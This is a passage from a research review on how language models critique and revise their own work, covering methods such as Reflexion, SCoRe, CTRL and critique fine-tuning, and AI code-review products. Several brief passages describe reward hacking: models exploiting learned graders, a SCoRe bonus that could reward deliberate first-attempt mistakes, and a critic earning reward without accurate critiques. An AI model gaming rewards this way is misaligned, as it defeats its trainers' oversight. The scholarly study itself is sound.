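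In most of these methods, a model turns the outside information into a critique before it revises. Any improvement may therefore come from the critique or from the information itself, and only some experiments separate the two effects.

### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, combined outside feedback with written self-criticism. Their method lets a language model retry a task without any change to its weights:

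1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program, a fixed rule or another model.
3. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the attempt and its score and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The reflection goes into a memory, which usually holds the last one to three. The actor reads the memory before its next attempt.

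The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. In one example from a text-based household game, the actor has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, overlooks the lamp on the same desk, and fails after trying desk 2. The reflection records that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the actor goes straight there, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

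The evaluator had different information in each experiment:

| Task | What the evaluator used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household game | A rule that flags repeated actions and attempts of more than 30 actions | 130 of 134 tasks completed |
| HotpotQA, questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | A match with the known answer | GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when given the relevant text |
| HumanEval, 164 short Python problems | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone |

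The HotpotQA results used oracle labels, so the loop could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The reflections still seem to have helped. Without them, the models solved none of the questions they had first failed when they retried. In a separate comparison, adding reflections gave 8 points more than only showing the model its last attempt.

Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval was a record in 2023, but Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, comes close on its first attempt, solving about 88% of the problems. Reflexion's evaluator ran each program on tests the model had written, without access to the hidden tests that determined the score. The execution was therefore external, but the expected outputs came from the model. If the model misreads a problem, it can write a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes.

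This may have happened on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, where Reflexion scored 77.1%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Of the programs that passed their own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues blamed these false passes for the lower score. However, a false pass on a first draft only leaves a wrong program unchanged. Since Reflexion scored below GPT-4 alone, it probably also broke some correct programs. Of the MBPP programs that failed their tests, 59% were correct.

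An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and reflections separately. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflections alone, and 68% with both. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when to stop and made harmful edits. With tests alone, it had evidence of errors, but its repairs did not address them. The 52% and 68% results each differ from GPT-4's unaided result by only four problems, so this is weak evidence that the critique and the test result depend on each other.

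### Repairing a program or writing a new one

If tests can identify a correct program, a model can keep writing new programs until one passes instead of repairing those that fail. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. For repair, a model wrote several programs, ran them against the full set of tests, explained each failure and wrote repairs. Writing n initial programs and m repairs of each produces n + nm programs, so the researchers compared the result with n + nm programs written from scratch.

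When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each problem in APPS, a set of programming challenges, and made one repair to each program, its pass rate was 5% higher in relative terms than when it wrote 20 programs without repair. Two initial programs with ten repairs for each gave a pass rate 3% lower than 22 programs without repair. Repair seems to work better when the model has many different starting points, since one of them is more likely to be close to a solution. GPT-3.5 gained little from repair on APPS, however many programs it generated.

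The researchers also changed the critique while keeping the test results the same. They asked human programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, and GPT-4 then wrote repairs based on those explanations. 52.6% of these repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. Both sets of repairs started from the same programs and error messages, so the difference came from the critiques. GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' explanations in 7 of 80.

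*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) describes a similar loop in which the simplest feedback is one sentence on whether the code is correct. In a fuller version, the model explains its code line by line, as in rubber duck debugging. The explanation was especially helpful when no tests were available.

Newer models are better at repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, and all of them solved more problems after up to four repairs. Their scores could not have fallen, because the loop stopped as soon as a program passed the same tests that determined the score. The comparison with five fresh programs on HumanEval is more informative:

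| Model | With repair | Five fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than writing fresh programs, but the comparison favours repair because it stopped at the first success. The model wrote five fresh programs for every problem, even when the first one passed.

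More specific error messages were easier to act on. Models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, which the error message gives, but only about 45% of those that ran and produced a wrong result. Arimbur also asked models to work out the cause of an error before repairing it. With this step, two rounds of repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 12.2 points instead of 6.7, and the 8B model's by 11.6 instead of 9.8. The extra gain is only a rough measure of what a critique adds to an error message, because the larger model's first-attempt score varied by three points between runs.

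### Search engines and other tools

Many answers have no tests to run. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had models check their answers with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a program that scores text for toxicity. The model writes a critique using the tool's output, revises its answer and repeats the process up to three or four times. To measure how much the tool contributed, the researchers also ran the loop without it. For ChatGPT, the results included:

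| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP, mathematics with tables | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Chance of toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

On factual questions, most of the improvement came from searching, which fits the earlier finding that a model can't check a fact it never learned. A method that searched while writing its first answer nearly matched CRITIC on HotpotQA, with 39.1%, but scored ten points below it on AmbigNQ, with 52.0%.

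Gou and colleagues concluded that tools are crucial, but their mathematics results give this conclusion weaker support. ChatGPT made most of its gains in mathematics without the interpreter, which reports errors and a program's result but not whether the result is right. On GSM8K, an older OpenAI model improved only with the interpreter. Its score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it.

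The toxicity result is due almost entirely to the tool. The critique only put the tool's score into words, as in "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model revised until the score was low enough. The same tool then measured the final result, so the experiment shows that a model can lower this score, but not that people would find the text less offensive.

### Whether the critic has to be stronger

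A second model has no test result unless someone supplies one, so its own ability matters more. Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the failures. With this help, repairing programs worked better than generating new ones at every budget.

A critic of the same size can also help. In *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one 7-billion-parameter model judges whether a post with an image is sarcastic, and another trained from the same base model criticises its reasoning. The first model's F1 was 81.1 before revision. It fell to 75.9 when the model revised alone, but rose to 81.5 with the critic, and to 83.1 after reinforcement learning had improved the critic. The comparison somewhat disadvantages self-revision, because the first model had learned to revise using the critic's feedback. The critic had also learned from examples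 by a stronger model.

A critic weaker than the writer is a more important case for oversight, since people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval), and a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticised an 8-billion-parameter one on 60 competition mathematics problems (AIME). In both cases, the stronger model then revised its answers.

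The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was right, and compared k revised answers with k fresh ones. Revision won or tied in every comparison. However, each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model, so a fairer comparison is with twice as many fresh answers:

| Test | 1 revised answer | 2 fresh answers | 8 revised answers | 16 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
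| GPQA Diamond | 52.0% | 62.1% | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| IFEval | 72.1% | 68.0% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| AIME | 75.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

On this basis, revision clearly helped only with instruction following. The small advantage on science at the larger budget may not mean that the critiques were accurate. The questions are multiple-choice, so a critique that only makes the model change its answer more often can raise the chance that one of eight answers is right.

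Jin and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the critique mattered. For each problem, they took a critique that had led to a correction, if there was one, and used it to revise all 16 answers. They did the same with a critique that had made a right answer wrong. On science, revisions scored 92.4% with the good critiques and 83.3% with the bad ones, which was slightly below fresh answers. On instruction following, they scored 90.9% and 88.0%, both far above the 77.8% for fresh answers. Since bad critiques worked almost as well as good ones on instruction following, much of the benefit there probably comes from rereading the instructions. The study did not test revision without a critique, which would have settled this.

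The researchers then trained strong models to answer as if they had already read a critique. For each question x, the strong model writes eight answers and the weak model criticises them. The strong model revises each answer, and the researchers keep a critique f only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. Training then returns to the original answer y. At each word t, it adjusts the model to reduce

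KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎)),

which measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word differ without the critique (left) and with it (right). The right-hand side stays fixed, so the model learns to predict without the critique what it would have predicted with it. Each round uses new answers and critiques, because the model's mistakes change as it learns.

Average accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, with a smaller pair of models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. Some of the improvement comes from the filter, which requires knowing which revised answers are correct. A weak supervisor would not have that information for tasks it can't evaluate.

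### Critiques of individual reasoning steps

A second model can criticise a solution as a whole or step by step. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), a supervising model marks each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect and explains what to change. In one example, the first four steps of a counting problem are right, but the fifth counts a case twice. The step-by-step critique confirms the first four steps and corrects the fifth by subtracting 1, which gives the right answer. A critique of only the final answer leads the solver to abandon a sound strategy for a different approach and make a new mistake.

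Chen compared the two kinds of critique using the same supervisor, along with a majority vote among five answers. The solver and supervisor were versions of GPT-5.4 with less and more reasoning effort:

| Test | Solver alone | Majority vote | Critique of final answer | Critique of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
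| LiveCodeBench, programming | – | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

The last two columns support the idea that a critique is more useful when it locates the error and identifies what to keep. But each score comes from a single run, AIME has only 30 problems, and the step-by-step scores are the best of up to four rounds.

The rise from 26.7% to 90.0% on AIME is doubtful. A vote can pick the right answer only if that answer appears often enough among the five answers, so a solver that is right 27% of the time could hardly reach 88.9% by voting. The 26.7% was probably measured under different test conditions.

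Chen also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the improvement and the supervisor's lead over the solver, which would suggest that critics need to be stronger than the solver. But the correlation across the 11 pairs of models listed in the paper is only about 0.64. The improvement and the lead are both calculated by subtracting the solver's own score, so an unduly low score would inflate both. In five of the 11 pairs, the solver's score with step-by-step critiques was lower than its listed score when working alone.

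The largest drops, 29 to 64 points, were on programming. Different test conditions may again explain part of them, but Chen's explanation is that the supervisor could only read the code, while many bugs show up only when a program runs. Chen proposes including test results in the critiques.

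## Training models to critique and correct their own work

Models prompted to correct their own work often fail because they change right answers to wrong ones or write poor critiques, and researchers have tried to fix both problems through training. Training can teach a model to revise its own answers, to write critiques that lead to good revisions, or to answer better at the first attempt because it has practised criticising. Each of these can make the final answer more accurate, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which skill a model has learned.

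### Learning to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its solutions to competition mathematics problems. In their method, SCoRe, the model solves a problem, receives an instruction to correct any errors, and writes a second solution. The instruction is always the same, whether or not the first solution was right.

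The model goes straight from its first solution to a second without writing a critique. One problem is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first solution, the model multiplies 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3, without mentioning the earlier mistake.

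Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second. Kumar and colleagues first trained it on cases in which it had turned a wrong solution into a right one. Its accuracy still fell on the second attempt, from 55.4% to 41.2%, perhaps because none of the examples showed a right solution that the model should leave alone. Adding such examples stopped the fall but produced almost no gain. They also tried training the model on wrong solutions paired with right ones to the same problem, and its accuracy then rose by 1.8 points on the second attempt. When they added unchanged right solutions to these pairs, the model no longer corrected any wrong solutions or spoiled any right ones on its second attempt.

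Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. First, the examples contain the mistakes the model made before training, and its mistakes change as it learns. During training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old solutions but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model can learn to write the best first solution it can and then repeat it with little or no change, which they call behaviour collapse.

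Reinforcement learning deals with the outdated examples, because the model practises on the mistakes it is currently making. It doesn't prevent the collapse. On the training problems, a model earns as much by solving a problem at once and repeating the solution as by correcting a mistake, and repetition is easier to learn. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model learns to maximise the average of

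r(y₂) − β × KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)).

Here x is the problem, y₂ is the model's second attempt at solving it, and r is 1 if that attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL term measures how much the model's first attempts differ from those of the original model, π₀, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Because the penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, the model can increase its reward only by improving its second attempts.

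The second stage trains both attempts, again with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and adds a bonus for progress:

r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)).

With α = 2, for example, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

| First and second solution | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
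| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |

As written, this formula gives a higher reward for correcting a mistake than for two correct solutions, so a model could learn to make mistakes on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were 60.0% accurate both with and without the bonus.

The results on 500 test problems give these fix and break rates:

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
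|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Imitating wrong-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement came from breaking fewer correct solutions. The untrained model fixed 23 problems and broke 79, while the trained one fixed 29 and broke 7. The gain from revising was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Each of these gains is about ten problems smaller than the full method's, so the evidence that both parts are necessary is limited.

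After training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the Python problems in HumanEval on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. The same experiment shows the effect of outdated examples. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired another model's programs almost as often as the SCoRe model did (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

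### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic and left the model that writes the answers unchanged. Their method, CTRL, scores a critique by what happens when the writer follows it. Given a programming problem x and a first program y′, the critic Q writes a critique c, and the writer π produces a new program y. Training maximises the average of R(y), where

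c ~ Q(· | x, y′) and y ~ π(· | x, y′, c),

and R(y) is 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Both models started as the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the training set had 18,820 problems from programming competitions. The critic sees no test results once training is over.

Few critiques lead to a working program, so the critic first needs good examples. Xie and colleagues ran each program and gave the results to the model, which used them to write a critique. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the results.

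The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several critiques of the same program. If one of four critiques leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. The critic learns to produce critiques like the successful one more often. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

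On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the writer solved 7.9% without a critique. Revision raised this to:

| Critic | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 16.2% |

After one round, the break rate was about 11% with CTRL and 23% with the untrained critic. An untrained critic did about as well as the trained one, at 11.8%, when it could see the test results, which the trained critic could not. The imitation stage of training made the critic better at judging whether a program was correct, but revisions based on its critiques were no more successful than those based on the untrained critic's. The reinforcement learning stage made the critiques much more useful, though it hardly changed the accuracy of the judgements.

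The critic also helped a stronger writer, GPT-4o, improve from 20.6% to 25.5% on CodeContests after five rounds. Results on other tests were weaker. On LiveCodeBench's newer problems, GPT-4o scored 34.1% with the trained critic but 35.5% with the untrained one. When Qwen2.5-Coder was the writer, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts.

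The reward depends only on the new program, not on whether the critique is accurate. A critic could earn it by describing a working solution without identifying the fault in the old program. It could also earn the reward with a bad critique if a strong writer ignored the critique and fixed the program anyway.

### Learning to answer by learning to criticise

In critique fine-tuning, a model practises criticising and then answers questions in the ordinary way, with no critique or revision. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, with answers of poor quality. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of them correct. The researchers then trained models to maximise

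log P(c | x, y),

the log of the probability of critique c given question x and answer y. The usual alternative is to train the model to reproduce an answer from the question. They compared the two on six mathematics tests, using 50,000 examples each time:

| Trained to produce | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
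| The original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o had judged right | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques might have an unfair advantage over training on answers if the critiques are longer or contain more of GPT-4o's knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on shorter critiques, so length explains little of the gain. Training on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than training on answers by GPT-4o. This suggests that the type of training data matters as well as the model that wrote it. But the critiques may include corrected solutions, and the model could be learning from those rather than from the criticism.

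Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, found a similar gain in a model that had also learned to revise. They trained Llama-3-70B on step-by-step critiques of solutions, which they selected without human labels. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it found an error and the revision then reached the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it found no error. First-attempt accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 50.4% to 57.6%. Repeated rounds of critique and revision by the trained model raised this only to 57.8%, or one more problem solved. However, the training data included the corrected solutions, which could account for much of the improvement in first attempts.

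### How checking entered the reasoning

Reasoning models check and revise their work as they write a solution, without being asked for a critique. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behaviour developed in R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question and earned rewards for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made the higher-scoring solutions in each group more likely. DeepSeek supplied no examples of checking and did not reward it directly.

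During training, the DeepSeek model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its solutions. In DeepSeek's example, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, breaks off to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation.

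Rewarding correct answers can indirectly encourage a model to check its work. A solution in which the model catches a mistake is more likely to end correctly, and the algorithm then reinforces the whole solution, including the check. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reflection as something that pretrained models already do occasionally and that reinforcement learning makes more frequent. R1-Zero also practised on its own current mistakes, as SCoRe requires, and it had no separate second attempt in which to repeat the first. The same process also reinforces useless checks when they appear in solutions that end correctly.

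### What the checks accomplish

Most checks confirm what the model has already written. Kang and colleagues looked at the end of the reasoning and found that over 90% of the passages after a first possible answer only confirmed it. Long and colleagues looked at all of the reasoning, using GPT-5 to label the steps that four open models took on mathematics problems. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up about a third of the total. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

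Checking can be worthwhile even when it rarely finds an error. If a model rechecks its work 20 times in a long solution and finds a mistake one time in ten, it corrects two mistakes, either of which could have made the answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that where models explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a right final answer (20% versus 5%).

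The effect of cutting checks therefore depends on which ones are cut. Long and colleagues built a system that detects when a model starts a recheck, looks up similar past rechecks, and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found errors. The system reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after its first or third possible answer, depending on the question. This reduced token use by 24.5%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%.

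Kang and colleagues also asked what models learn from examples of reflection. They cut long solutions off after one to six candidate answers and trained two small models on 28 million tokens of each version. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longest examples than with the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. Examples in which a wrong answer became right were no more useful than examples in which a right answer stayed right. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the accuracy of their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points and increased the contribution of later reflection by at most 0.3.

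These results resemble those of critique fine-tuning, since practice at checking seems to produce better answers but not better corrections. However, Kang and colleagues counted everything before the first possible answer as part of the first attempt. If a model had become better at catching mistakes before that point, as *ReasoningFlow* suggests it can, that would also have improved its first answer.

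### A critique mechanism inside the model

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, from March 2026, also examines how models answer correctly when an inserted error remains in their reasoning. To test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again, the researchers hid the question in one test and, in another, made the final answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the reasoning. The models still answered correctly in some cases. Qwen3-4B's corrections were more explicit, and it stated them for 43% of the errors inserted in its reasoning on school problems and 82% of those on competition problems.

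The researchers then compared the model's hidden states in two kinds of run that both ended in a right answer, one with an inserted error and one without. For each question q and layer ℓ, they averaged the hidden states over the words of the final answer, and took the mean difference across about 1,000 questions:

v = mean over q of [h(with error) − h(without error)].

They call v the critique vector. The words it made more likely included "Wait", "However" and "Nope". They also added αv to a model's hidden states while it worked, to strengthen the tendency (α > 0) or weaken it (α < 0). With α = 1, models found about 5 percentage points more of the errors in ProcessBench, the test of locating the first wrong step. On school problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to almost 90%, and with α = −1 it fell to just over 50%.

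This is good evidence that the vector affects how models respond to errors, but inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 are easy to recognise. Models seldom recovered from wrong conclusions they reached by themselves. The paper reports recovery on at most 1.9% of all problems, and its figures imply recovery on between 0% and 11% of the problems where the reasoning was wrong. Adding the vector made little difference on ordinary competition problems. The largest DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Strengthening the tendency also made some models reject correct reasoning more often.

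### Tasks without an answer key

A program can't check an essay or a research report the way it checks a sum, so developers can write criteria and have a model grade answers against them. In Constitutional AI, a model compared replies using general principles, while newer methods use separate criteria for each request. The criteria for a letter complaining about a late parcel might be that it gives the order date, asks for a refund and stays polite. The grader scores the answer on each criterion, and the total becomes the reward.

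A model that grades its own work may miss the same flaws it missed when writing, and even with a separate grader, a model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero to reason because a model could earn high scores from them without solving the problem. It did use them to train R1 on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to the same kind of exploitation. To guard against this, some researchers update the grading criteria as the writing model changes, and others train a critic to propose likely failures that something outside the model then checks.

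Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained a critic and a writer together in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026). They first showed that a critique's usefulness depends on the writer. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but they helped the same writer barely more than smaller critics' critiques did. Larger writers improved more with the same critiques.

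Their reward, TAIScore, is meant to prevent a critic from getting credit for an unrelated improvement. A judge, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first text, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the writer followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether everything still fits the request, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Training alternates between two steps:

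1. The critic writes four critiques of each text, the writer revises the text with each one, and GRPO trains the critic on the scores.
2. The writer revises new texts with the improved critic's help. A judge that can't see the critiques selects revisions that are better than the originals, and the writer learns to prefer them, so that it writes more like them at the first attempt.

Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B, and they went through three rounds. Scores on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, were as follows:

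| Critiques used to train the writer | Score without revision |
|---|---|
| None (the original writer) | 72.3 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.4 |
| Critic rewarded for critiques that look good | 75.2 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.6 |
| Critic trained once with TAIScore | 76.0 |
| Critic and writer trained together | 76.7 |

An untrained but much larger critic provided most of the gain. Joint training scored 0.8 points higher than training the critic once, and the study doesn't report how much scores would vary if the whole training were repeated. Human readers favoured joint training more strongly. In a blind test on 50 prompts, they preferred it 36 times and the single round of critic training 5 times.

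The study also tested whether the content of a critique matters. Before the writer was trained, revising with no critique raised the score by 1.0 point, as did revising with a generic critique. Revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.6, and revising with the trained critic's critique of the text itself raised it by 2.8. About a third of the 2.8-point gain therefore came from rewriting alone, and the rest depended on having the right critique.

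### Gains at equal compute

With SCoRe, revising solutions improved accuracy more than writing additional ones, even when the total number of solutions was the same. Voting among 32 solutions to each problem improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16, revising each once and then voting improved it by 10.5. The benefit is smaller when each problem gets only one revision. SCoRe then reached 64.4%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt, a gain of 2.6 points for about twice the work.

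On the competition problems, Zheng and colleagues found a critic more useful for discarding solutions than for revising them. They had the trained model write 96 solutions to each problem, removed those in which it found an error, and took a vote among the rest. This scored 66.6%, just six problems more than the 65.4% from a plain vote among 512 solutions, but it needed only 192 calls to the model per problem, including the critiques. Revision did better on a set of standardised exam questions, where it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 63.7%, while a vote among 96 solutions reached 61.0%.

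CTRL beat the other critics over the same number of rounds, so training the critic helped. It is less certain that revising a program with CTRL beats sampling new ones, because five rounds can take 11 calls to a model and Xie and colleagues' main results compare this with a single program. Their argument that good critiques beat repeated sampling is based on a simulation.

Better first answers need no such correction, because the trained model still writes only one answer. The extra computation happens during training, and critique fine-tuning needed relatively little. It scored 50.2% on five mathematics tests after 8 GPU-hours, while a small-scale replication of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning scored 50.9% after 1,152. The 8 hours don't include the computation GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. Kim and colleagues matched the number of training pairs across their critics, but they didn't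 train a writer on the best of several fresh texts for comparison, so their gains could partly come from selecting better examples.

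## AI code-review products

Several companies now sell AI tools that critique code in everyday programming. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, which a colleague reads and comments on before anyone merges it into the project's code. OpenAI's Codex code review, Anthropic's Code Review, GitHub's Copilot code review and Cursor's Bugbot write such comments automatically, and most are critiques.

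### From a code fragment to a whole project

CriticGPT had access to only one piece of code. Current AI reviewers start from the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, and can also look through the repository, the project's collection of files. Suppose a change makes a function return a price in cents instead of dollars. The new function may be correct, but another file may still add its result to an amount in dollars. To find this bug, the reviewer has to search for where the project uses the function.

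Trębacz and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to read the repository and run code during review. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the added access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved it further. Users can adjust the balance between precision and recall by asking in plain language for only the most critical problems or for as many findings as possible. CriticGPT's researchers had adjusted this balance with a numerical weight.

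Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a review by several agents, which are models that carry out a task using tools:

1. The agents look for bugs in parallel, with more agents for larger changes.
2. They check the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms.
3. They rank the remaining bugs by severity.
4. The system posts one overview comment and a separate comment on each bug.

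A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the tool found an older bug in neighbouring code that erased stored encryption keys. Someone reading only the changed lines would probably have missed it.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests and released it to business customers in 2026 as a research preview. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

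### What the products owe to critic research

OpenAI's reviewer has a documented link to research on critics through Trębacz and the acknowledged influence of CriticGPT. In a talk, Trębacz described the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice". She also said that programmers' responses to its comments could provide training signals for recursive reward modelling, a 2018 proposal in which each trained model helps people evaluate the next.

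Software engineers had begun automating code review before oversight researchers trained critics. In 2018, Anshul Gupta and Neel Sundaresan at Microsoft trained a model on past reviews to suggest suitable comments for new code. AUGER, a system from 2022, used a pretrained language model to write new comments. Google's AutoCommenter points out where code departs from recommended coding practices. These systems were built to save reviewers time, not out of worry that people might become unable to judge the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) still treats this work as separate from oversight research, placing Constitutional AI "outside software engineering".

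In its announcement, Anthropic said it built its product because the amount of code per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and reviewing it had become a bottleneck. The announcement doesn't mention research on critics. That research was one source of OpenAI's reviewer, but AI code review in general shouldn't be attributed to it, since any company with a capable language model and a backlog of pull requests could have arrived at the same product without it.

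### How often people act on the comments

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Reviewers sometimes suggest replacement code that the programmer can insert directly. Projects adopted 16.6% of such suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Because the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. The AI reviewers also made about 73,000 suggestions that projects did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people.

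Other sources report much higher rates of success. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects and found that people had marked most of the discussions as resolved. The figures differ partly because each source counts something different:

| Source | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
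| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
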